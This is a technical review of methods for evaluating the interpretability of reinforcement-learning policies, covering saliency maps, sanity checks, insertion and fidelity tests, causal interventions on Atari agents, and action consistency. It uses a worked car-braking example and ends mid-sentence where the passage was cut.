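# Evaluating the interpretability of reinforcement learning policies beyond saliency maps

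## Learned policies, saliency maps and what an evaluation criterion is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Its uses include playing games, controlling robots and managing communication networks. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and people can learn almost nothing from its numerical weights about why the agent takes a particular action.

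Interpretability researchers try to close this gap. Their most familiar product is the saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input mattered to an action. Without such a map, they can also check whether a policy acts similarly in similar states, whether someone can correctly say what it would do if one feature were different, and whether a reader can predict its actions.

### States, actions and return

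At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a new state and a reward $r_t$, a single number. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) describes a state as a list of features $f_1, \dots, f_n$, each with its own range of values. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action per state, $\pi(s) = a$, and stochastic if it gives each action a probability in that state, $\pi(a \mid s)$.

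The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted version, which Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90. The Q-function is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

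$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right].$$

The value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy would take. The advantage of $a$ is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behavior in that state. Some agents learn $Q$ with a network and take the action with the highest value. Others learn the policy directly, with a network that computes one raw score per action (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. Saliency methods are applied to a particular output, generally one of these quantities.

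The state an agent receives varies widely between tasks. The usual test bed is the set of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, where the input is typically the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) shrink each frame to a grey square of 80 by 80 pixels, giving 6,400 brightness values. An object such as a ball is a pattern that moves across these values, so no single value represents it.

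The alternative is a short list of named features. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use a version of the table-tennis game Pong that describes each state with 20 numbers, and a driving task, MountainCar, that uses two, position and velocity. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe every object on the screen by its type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous coordinates, then compute relations such as distance and speed.

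The choice between named features and images affects every test of interpretability. Testing how a policy responds when the opponent is higher up takes a change to one number with named features, whereas an image has to be redrawn so that it still looks like the game. But to get named features, something has to extract the objects first. Delfosse and colleagues assume a ready-made extractor in their main experiments, and a test on named features assumes that the extractor's output is correct.

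### How a saliency map is made

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort the saliency maps in use for reinforcement learning into gradient (or Jacobian), perturbation, object and attention maps. A gradient map scores each pixel by how fast an output changes as that pixel changes. Near a given state $s_0$, a straight-line approximation $Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b$ holds, with

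$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0},$$

and the size of each entry of $w$ is the score of one pixel. Wang and colleagues made such maps for the racing game Enduro, from a network that computes value and advantage separately. The map for value lit up the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The map for advantage lit up mainly when a car was immediately in front, which is when the choice of action matters. A weakness of the method, as Greydanus and colleagues point out, is that following the gradient tends to lead away from anything that looks like a real frame.

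Their own method is a perturbation map. It blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network again and records how far the logits move. If $I$ is the original frame, $A$ a blurred copy and $M$ a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score of the location is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi) \rVert^2$, with earlier frames left as they were. Greydanus and colleagues compute it once per five pixels in each direction to save time. They chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and a colour of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without putting a new object on the screen.

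Masking whole objects gives a coarser map that is easier to read. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by matching it against a stored template, paint it over with the background colour to get a state $s_o$, and score it as $Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$. A positive score means that the estimated return is higher with the object present (for example, food), and a negative score means that it is lower (such as with an enemy).

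Attention maps are computed inside the agent. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built a network that turns the frame into a grid and stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each cell. A memory module produces a query vector. The network multiplies the query with every key, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and passes on only the weighted sum of the values. The attention map shows these weights. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the action, so the map is more closely tied to the agent's computation than one made by probing the agent from outside. The map is still incomplete because each cell already mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, and Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

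In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes an output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. They then add up the pixel scores for each object to get one number per object instead of a heatmap.

A saliency map can be made by slightly changing one pixel, blurring a region or removing an object. A policy can react strongly to one of these changes and hardly at all to another, so two maps of the same action may differ even if both were calculated correctly. A high score also doesn't show how the policy uses the marked region. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had rarely tested the explanations they drew from such maps.

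### Equal return, different reasons

Training maximises return, and benchmark tables report it, but return cannot show why an agent acts as it does. Return is the sum of rewards along the states an agent visits, so two policies that take the same actions in all of those states collect the same return on average, even if one depends on a feature that the other does not use.

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately built such a case. They trained agents to copy a strong expert and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to use the game itself. All agents reached or passed human baseline scores, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48.4% judged the agent that relied on hints to have the more robust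 strategy, while 35.5% chose the control agent.

Pong contains an unintended shortcut. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball, and an agent can do about as well by following the paddle as by following the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that high-scoring agents had learned to rely on the opponent. When the researchers hid its paddle, the agent failed even to catch the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) shows a Pong agent that reaches the maximum score while using the vertical position of the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position.

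A failure after a change like this does not quite prove that the agent was acting for the wrong reason, because a network may also fail on a frame unlike any it was trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, partly address this problem by making games easier. In one variant of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. All the objects look as they did in training, and only the link between opponent and ball is gone. Across 15 games with one variant each, human players improved on 13, while the scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, fell by more than half on 10. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents pick "the right actions for the wrong reasons". Their design rules out difficulty as the cause of the drop. Unfamiliarity could still explain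 it in some variants, although the Pong variant nearly rules this out.

Beylier and colleagues compared agents with matching scores and found differences that the scores did not show. In Breakout, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and QR-DQN, both ended at around 400 points, but the bricks accounted for about 20% of the saliency in the PPO agents and about 60% in the QR-DQN agents. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the PPO agents played much as before, while the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some points in training.

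### A car that brakes for the wrong colour

An invented illustration, small enough to check by hand, makes the same problem exact. A car approaches an obstacle. Its state has three named features: the distance $d$, a whole number from 0 to 5; the speed $v$, which is 0, 1 or 2; and the colour $c$ of a roadside sign, red or blue. That makes $6 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ states. The car has two actions, to brake or to drive on, and it brakes when

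$$2v + [c = \text{red}] - d + 0.5 > 0 .$$

The bracket equals 1 if the sign is red and 0 if it is blue. Higher speed raises the sum and greater distance lowers it, as they should. The 0.5 prevents ties, because all the other terms are whole numbers and so the sum can never be zero.

The colour of the sign should not affect braking, but sometimes it does. At distance 3 and speed 1, the sum is $-0.5$ with a blue sign, and the car drives on. With a red sign it is $+0.5$, and the car brakes. At distance 5 and speed 0, the car drives on whatever the colour. If every sign during training had been red, the policy would have taken the same actions as one that ignores colour and brakes when $2v - d + 1.5 > 0$. The two would have earned the same return, and more driving past red signs would not have revealed a difference between them.

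### What gets evaluated

People use "interpretable" to describe a policy, the form in which it is written, and an explanation of it. Switching between these three uses causes a good deal of confusion.

A policy can be regular or erratic. A regular policy takes the same or nearly the same action in states that differ only in something irrelevant. The car's policy fails to do this wherever the sign determines its action. Regularity depends only on which action the policy takes in each state, so a neural network and a decision tree that give the same action in every state are equally regular.

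The same policy can be written in a readable or an unreadable form. Kohler and colleagues give an example from MountainCar, where a policy with three actions reduces to three weighted sums of position and velocity. One of them is $0.969 \times$ position $- 30.830 \times$ velocity $+ 0.575$, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum. The same policy could also be stored in a file and run with a single "predict" command, in which case a reader would not see the sums. A short form is not enough either. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) separates the readability of a model's structure from the understandability of its variables, because even in a simple tree, a threshold does not help if its variable means nothing to a person.

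Finally, fidelity is whether an explanation is true of the policy it describes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers commonly measure it by removing whatever the explanation marks as critical and checking that the agent's performance drops, then removing what it marks as unimportant and checking that performance holds. "The car brakes when the obstacle is close for its speed" is a clear explanation that most people would accept. But it leaves out the sign, so it cannot be right for both colours in states where the sign's colour determines whether the car brakes.

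A decision tree can fall under either of the last two headings, depending on how it is used. Delfosse and colleagues train a small network to choose actions, convert it into a tree, and then use the tree in its place. The tree is now the policy, and the main question is whether people can read it. If the network still chose the actions and the tree only described it, the tree would be a surrogate policy, a simpler model trained to copy the original, and its fidelity to the network would need checking. Saulières makes the same distinction, calling policies that are interpretable by design "intrinsic" and explanations generated after training "post-hoc".

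A policy that meets one criterion may fail another. The car's rule fits on one line and anyone can work through it, but it makes the car react to an irrelevant sign. A policy of never braking is perfectly regular and has an even shorter rule, but it makes the car crash.

Researchers still do not agree on which of these properties "interpretability of a policy" refers to. Kohler and colleagues write that "there is no clear definition of policy interpretability", though they see agreement that it should relate to simulatability, roughly how well a person can work out the policy's action in a given state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) collects competing definitions, one about presenting something in terms a human understands and another about whether a user can predict a method's result correctly and efficiently. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable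 Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper announcing a workshop on the subject, called the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of leaves on a tree, but concedes that only controlled user studies could show whether fewer leaves help people.

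Without a definition, a practical approach is to state a criterion precisely enough that a policy can fail it. "Acts alike in similar states" becomes a criterion once someone specifies which states count as similar, how much two actions may differ, and which states to average over. For the car, a tester can average over all 36 states. An Atari game has too many states for that, so testers take a sample, and the obvious sample is the agent's own play. But in Pong, the ball and the opponent move together in almost all of the states the agent encounters, so testers using this sample can barely distinguish a policy that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent.

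## How saliency maps are tested and what the tests leave open

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network, so researchers test whether a map has properties that a correct one should have. For example, it should depend on what the network learned, and hiding the pixels it marks should affect the action. Researchers developed many of these tests for image classifiers and later adapted them to agents.

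### Sanity checks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces a network's weights, which hold everything it learned in training, with random numbers. If the map stays much the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. For example, the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the gradient map $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map and the gradient method passes.

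For deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues either randomised the layers one after another until no trained weights remained, or randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They also compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists their three measures of similarity: the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the structural similarity of the two images, and the correlation between summaries of their edges. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly depended on the weights.

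Later work made such failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) notes that integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, passes only if the tester keeps the plus and minus signs of the scores.

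Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, brought the check to reinforcement learning. They trained agents on four Atari games and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game:

- occlusion, which covers one square patch at a time
- the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues
- RISE, which hides random parts of the frame
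- LIME, which divides the frame into patches and fits a simple model to the effect of deleting them
- SARFA, a method designed for agents

Most of the maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, but the blurring method's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which affects the action most directly. To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. The original formula adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions, and when they counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights. LIME also did badly on the edge measure, probably for the harmless reason that all its maps of a frame share the same patch borders.

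Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that do not work at all. This seems right, because faulty methods can easily pass it. In the linear example, a method that swapped the two scores and displayed $(w_2, w_1)$ would also pass.

### Insertion curves

An insertion test checks whether the pixels marked by a saliency map drive the action. The tester hides the whole frame, then uncovers it bit by bit, starting with the pixels that the map scores highest. After each step, the tester runs the network and records its output for the action it chose on the full frame. If the map is right, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against the share of pixels uncovered. A deletion test starts with the full frame and removes the highest-scoring pixels first.

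Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They hid pixels in two ways, with black or with random noise, and measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action. The Q-value mostly reflects how good the situation is, while the advantage isolates the choice of action. Their average areas for Pac-Man include a baseline map of random scores:

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
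|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

When the test hid pixels with black, SARFA was the best method for the advantage, but when the test used noise, SARFA did worse than random scores. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, no method beat random scores on the advantage with noise. Huber and colleagues then changed how the methods themselves hid pixels, so that SARFA used noise and occlusion used a grey patch. Both methods now did well on the noise test but fell to about the level of random scores on the black one. The curves therefore partly measure whether the saliency method and the test hide pixels in the same way.

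No method did well throughout, even though the settings were chosen for their scores on this same kind of test. Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations and picked the best-scoring ones among those that needed at most three seconds per map.

An agent's reaction to a half-hidden frame is hard to interpret because it never saw such frames in training. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this problem by training agents to play Connect Four with the colours of some pieces hidden. Each saliency method then selects which colours an agent sees, and agents using different methods play against each other. In a separate task where the researchers knew which pieces mattered, guided backpropagation was among the methods that found them far better than a sampling method based on game theory. Yet guided backpropagation failed the original sanity checks,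 so a method's reputation can depend a lot on which test people cite.

### SARFA and its chess puzzles

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, had already objected to counting changes in every action. In their example, a chess position, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in this, but the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues mark it as important because removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays. A black pawn also gets a high score, because removing it would make a different bishop move attractive.

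SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, tries to leave out both pieces. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state without feature $f$. The method first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}} .$$

The drop in this share, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$, measures specificity. If losing the queen lowers every Q-value equally, the share does not move and $\Delta p = 0$. To measure relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes shares for the others:

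$$P_{\text{other}}(s,b) = \frac{e^{Q(s,b)}}{\sum_{c \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,c)}}, \qquad b \neq \hat a .$$

It compares these shares before and after the removal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The final score combines the two measures:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p} .$$

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Suppose that removing a piece cuts the chosen move's share by 0.4. If the other moves keep their shares, $K = 1$ and the score is about 0.57. If those shares shift so much that $D_{KL} = 9$, then $K = 0.1$ and the score drops to 0.16.

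Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, with or without a map of the solution found by the program Stockfish. Players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.7% with no map. The older maps seem to have misled them, since they solved 40.8% with the blurring method's maps and 24.6% with those of Iyer and colleagues. (The paper's text describes this last result as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its own figures.) Three stronger players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated these pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

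These results are good evidence that SARFA's maps help people with chess, but weaker evidence that the maps accurately describe an agent's reasoning. A map of a puzzle's solution can help people by giving them a hint, and as Huber and colleagues point out, agreement with experts measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. The same limitation applies to a finding Saulières reports, that agents' maps became more like human visual attention during training. The measured results also do not concern a learned policy, because Stockfish picks its moves by searching ahead with a heuristic score, although Puri and colleagues show example maps for several learned agents.

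SARFA has some further limits, described in the paper that introduced it. It removes pieces but never adds any, so it cannot mark an empty square as important, although empty squares and files often are important in chess. It also removes only one piece at a time, which can give wrong scores when two pieces matter only together.

### Fidelity and stability in XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of testing into a standard package. It covers two Atari games with image input and four tasks with named features. Those four tasks range from Cart Pole, with four features per state, to a commercial basketball game with 520.

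Two of its fidelity measures replace features with zeros and record how often the agent still takes the same action. The share should be low after masking the features that an explanation ranks highest, and high after masking those it ranks lowest. The other two measures add a little random noise to the top $k$ or the bottom $k$ features, which turns the state $x$ into $x'$, and record the average change in the model's output $f$:

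$$\text{prediction gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\right].$$

Xiong and colleagues combine the results for all values of $k$. The gap should be larger for the important features than for the unimportant ones. Here are some of their figures:

| Method | Lunar Lander, important | Lunar Lander, unimportant | Cart Pole, important | Cart Pole, unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularLIME | 6.18 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
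| Integrated gradients | 5.93 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| TabularSHAP | 5.26 | 4.90 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| SARFA | 4.95 | 5.17 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Perturbation (after Greydanus) | 4.85 | 5.53 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In both tasks, noise on the features that SARFA and the perturbation method ranked as unimportant changed the output more than noise on the features they ranked as important. The same happened in a third task, Flappy Bird, but not in the basketball game or the Atari games.

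TabularSHAP, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, trains an ensemble of decision trees to copy the agent and then explains the trees. In Cart Pole it was the best of all seven methods on both masking measures, but its order in the noise test is also backwards. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that noise introduces, but masking has its own problem, because the zero it substitutes is often a meaningful value. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. For the invented car that brakes when $2v + [c = \text{red}] - d + 0.5 > 0$, setting the distance to zero moves the obstacle to the bumper instead of hiding it, so the car brakes at any speed.

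The benchmark's stability measure asks how much an explanation $e_x$ changes when the input barely does:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)} .$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero, and lower scores mean more stable explanations. In Cart Pole, integrated gradients scored 13.7, while SARFA and the perturbation method each scored more than 54. However, a map that gives every pixel the same score in every frame is perfectly stable but useless. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar case when comparing several methods on Atari and other games. RISE was the most stable method in every game, but its maps were nearly uniform.

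### What people conclude from the maps

These tests all concern the scores on the map. Atrey and colleagues asked whether the explanations people base on those scores are true. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated a bright area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour.

Only 3 of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside it. The agent left the pellet and carried on as it had in training.

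Some of the other claims could not be tested as written. One was that an agent saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Such interpretations still appear. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets a target's growing saliency as reflecting "the agent's precision and intent". A saliency score cannot distinguish intent from any other reason the output might depend on the target's position.

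Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a fixed form:

> {concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behavior B}

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. Put in the fixed form, this claim has three parts, each of which could turn out to be false: the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and this recognition leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there.

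To test such a claim, someone has to change the game and see what happens, and Atrey and colleagues sort the possible changes by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | stays | stays | noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | stays | mirroring a symmetric board |
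| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency maps rely on blurring or masking parts of a frame, which produces images the game could never draw, and the network may not respond sensibly to them. An intervention can also change more than the tester intended, which research on causality calls a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving the player to see whether its position matters also changes its distance to every enemy. Whether a change preserves the semantics depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the Breakout wall preserves the tunnel, so it suits a claim about tunnels but not one about the left side of the screen.

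### Three case studies

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in ToyBox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set every part of the game state. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made object, perturbation and gradient maps.

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, along with its tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the saliency around the tunnel should have stayed much the same wherever the tunnel was. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which rules out the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent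 may still sometimes aim at tunnels.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. To test this, Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, set it to random values, or reset it to zero every few steps. The agent did worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time as in the normal game.

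For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.041 with the fixed score, 0.119 with the countdown, 0.142 with random values and 0.274 with the resets. According to the main text, only one of these correlations is significant, but the appendix shows that all except the 0.041 are. This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because the p-values appear to treat 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent observations, which they are not, and even a correlation of 0.274 means that one quantity accounts for under 8% of the variation in the other.

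The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, as the drop in performance proves. But it looked much the same whether the change did little harm or a lot, so no one could have learned from it what the agent used the score for.

The last case concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become more salient as they came closer to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Across 1,000 frames of play, object maps showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency for the five enemies. Perturbation maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations for perturbation maps shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, so changing the distance had next to no effect on saliency in these maps.

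Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their few experiments, on two games with one training algorithm, show that plausible explanations based on the maps can fail, but not how often this happens.

### Better maps, or better use of them

One answer to this criticism is that the maps have improved. Zuo and colleagues train a separate network, VisionMask, to produce a small mask for each possible action. The training aims for masks that preserve the agent's choice when everything outside them is replaced with background, and that leave the agent with no clear preference when the area inside them is removed. In Super Mario Bros, the agent took its original action on 95.9% of frames when everything outside the mask was replaced. The figure was 16.9% with the maps of SARFA and of Greydanus and colleagues as masks.

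The gap is weaker evidence for VisionMask than it looks, because VisionMask trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and the older maps were never meant to serve as masks. The choice of filler also matters here. With black instead of the game's background, VisionMask's insertion score in the same game fell from 67.5 to 51.7. Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agent, and over 89% found them helpful. But nobody had to use a map to work out anything about the agent, so the study cannot show whether the maps improved people's understanding or only made them feel that they understood.

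A stronger defence of saliency maps is to accept what Atrey and colleagues found and use the maps to produce hypotheses for experiments. Beylier and colleagues do this by averaging each object's saliency over a fixed set of frames, comparing agents trained under different conditions, repeating their main results with other saliency methods, and then running a behavioural test. As a control for their Breakout test with recoloured bricks, they also recoloured the score display and the wall, which the maps had marked as unimportant, and every agent played much as before.

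They also built a version of Pong with two balls, varied which ball earned rewards, and found that the reward scheme determined which ball became more salient. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the more salient ball, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Some agents had trained with a second ball that earned no reward, yet their maps still marked it as somewhat salient, and they sometimes went after it. The maps had suggested a flaw in what these agents learned, and the experiment confirmed it.

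Another of their experiments is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, and the agent's saliency maps gave more weight to joint sensing than to vision, as if it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that moved around gave the buttons more weight. This fits the memorisation hypothesis, but it compares the maps of two groups of agents. Moving the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

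*STAR* (2026) applies the same combination to robot policies that act on camera images, which it tries to improve. It first masks the object that the robot should handle and measures how the network's internal state changes. It then uses gradient maps to check how much of the final action's sensitivity falls on that object. The researchers chose this region in advance, so the maps could have failed to match it.

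This defence holds up, but only because the experiments provide the proof. Beylier and colleagues themselves write that saliency alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. They add that scores per object can hide relations such as distances and velocities, and the Amidar hypothesis was about one such relation, the distance to an enemy.

### Questions a heat map cannot answer

Even a perfect map leaves out things people want to know about a policy. In the car's rule, the gradient is 2 for speed, 1 for a red sign and −1 for distance. A heat map that shows only the size of an effect, as the squared differences of Greydanus and colleagues do, gives distance and the red sign the same brightness, so a reader cannot see that a red sign makes the car more likely to brake and a greater distance makes it less likely.

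Keeping the plus and minus signs solves this for the car because its rule is a weighted sum. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that keeping the signs does not work in general. The theorem applies to methods, such as integrated gradients, that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Using such scores to infer how a model would respond to a changed feature may be no better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and the scores may well be informative for a particular agent, but the user cannot tell from the scores alone whether they are.

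A map also does not show how far a feature would have to change before the agent acted differently. For example, when the sign is blue, the car drives on both at distance 5 and speed 0 and at distance 3 and speed 1, and the gradient map is the same in both states. In the first state, the obstacle would have to be five units closer before the car braked, and turning the sign red would make no difference. In the second, the car would brake if the obstacle were one unit closer or if the sign were red.

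An explanation that is true in one state may no longer be true once the car moves. At distance 3 and speed 1, the colour of the sign decides whether the car brakes. One unit further on, at the same speed, the car brakes whatever the colour, yet the gradient map is still the same. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that a saliency map explains one situation and does not "guarantee that the explanation is applicable to a different scenario". Finding out which other states an explanation applies to requires comparing the policy's actions across many states. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mostly concentrate on feature scores and ignore whether the policy itself is robust or generalises.

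## Action consistency across similar states

Action consistency is the degree to which a policy takes the same or nearly the same action in states judged similar. It matters for interpretability because a policy that takes similar actions across many states needs fewer rules to describe it. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use this consistency when copying a network's policy into a list of rules. They divide the states into regions, fit a simple formula for the action in each region, and merge similar adjacent regions to shorten the list.

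To measure consistency, a tester has to decide how to compare two actions and which pairs of states to compare. The same policy can score very differently depending on which pairs the tester chooses.

### Comparing two actions

If a policy is deterministic and chooses from a fixed list of actions, two actions either match or they don't. Let $D$ be a distribution over pairs of similar states. The consistency of the policy is then the expected agreement over those pairs:

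$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,s') \sim D}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s) = \pi(s')\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. A score of 0.9 means that the policy takes the same action in 90% of the pairs.

For a stochastic policy, the tester compares action probabilities. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of actions. The paper takes the maximum of this distance over all states within a fixed radius of $s$, so the result reflects a large change at a single nearby state, which an average could hide.

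Checking whether two states have the same most likely action can give a different result from measuring the total variation distance between their action distributions. If a car brakes with probability 0.51 in one state and 0.49 in the next, its most likely action changes, but the distance is only 0.02. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the most likely action stays the same, but the distance is 0.3. Comparing the most likely actions is better for an agent that always takes its most likely action, and total variation distance is better for one that samples its actions from the distribution.

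Neither comparison measures certainty, which *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) defines as the average probability of the actions an agent takes during an episode. A policy could have high certainty and still act differently in similar states, for example by assigning 99% probability to braking at a red sign and 99% to driving on at a blue one.

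When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, they almost never match exactly. The natural measure is the change in action per unit change in state,

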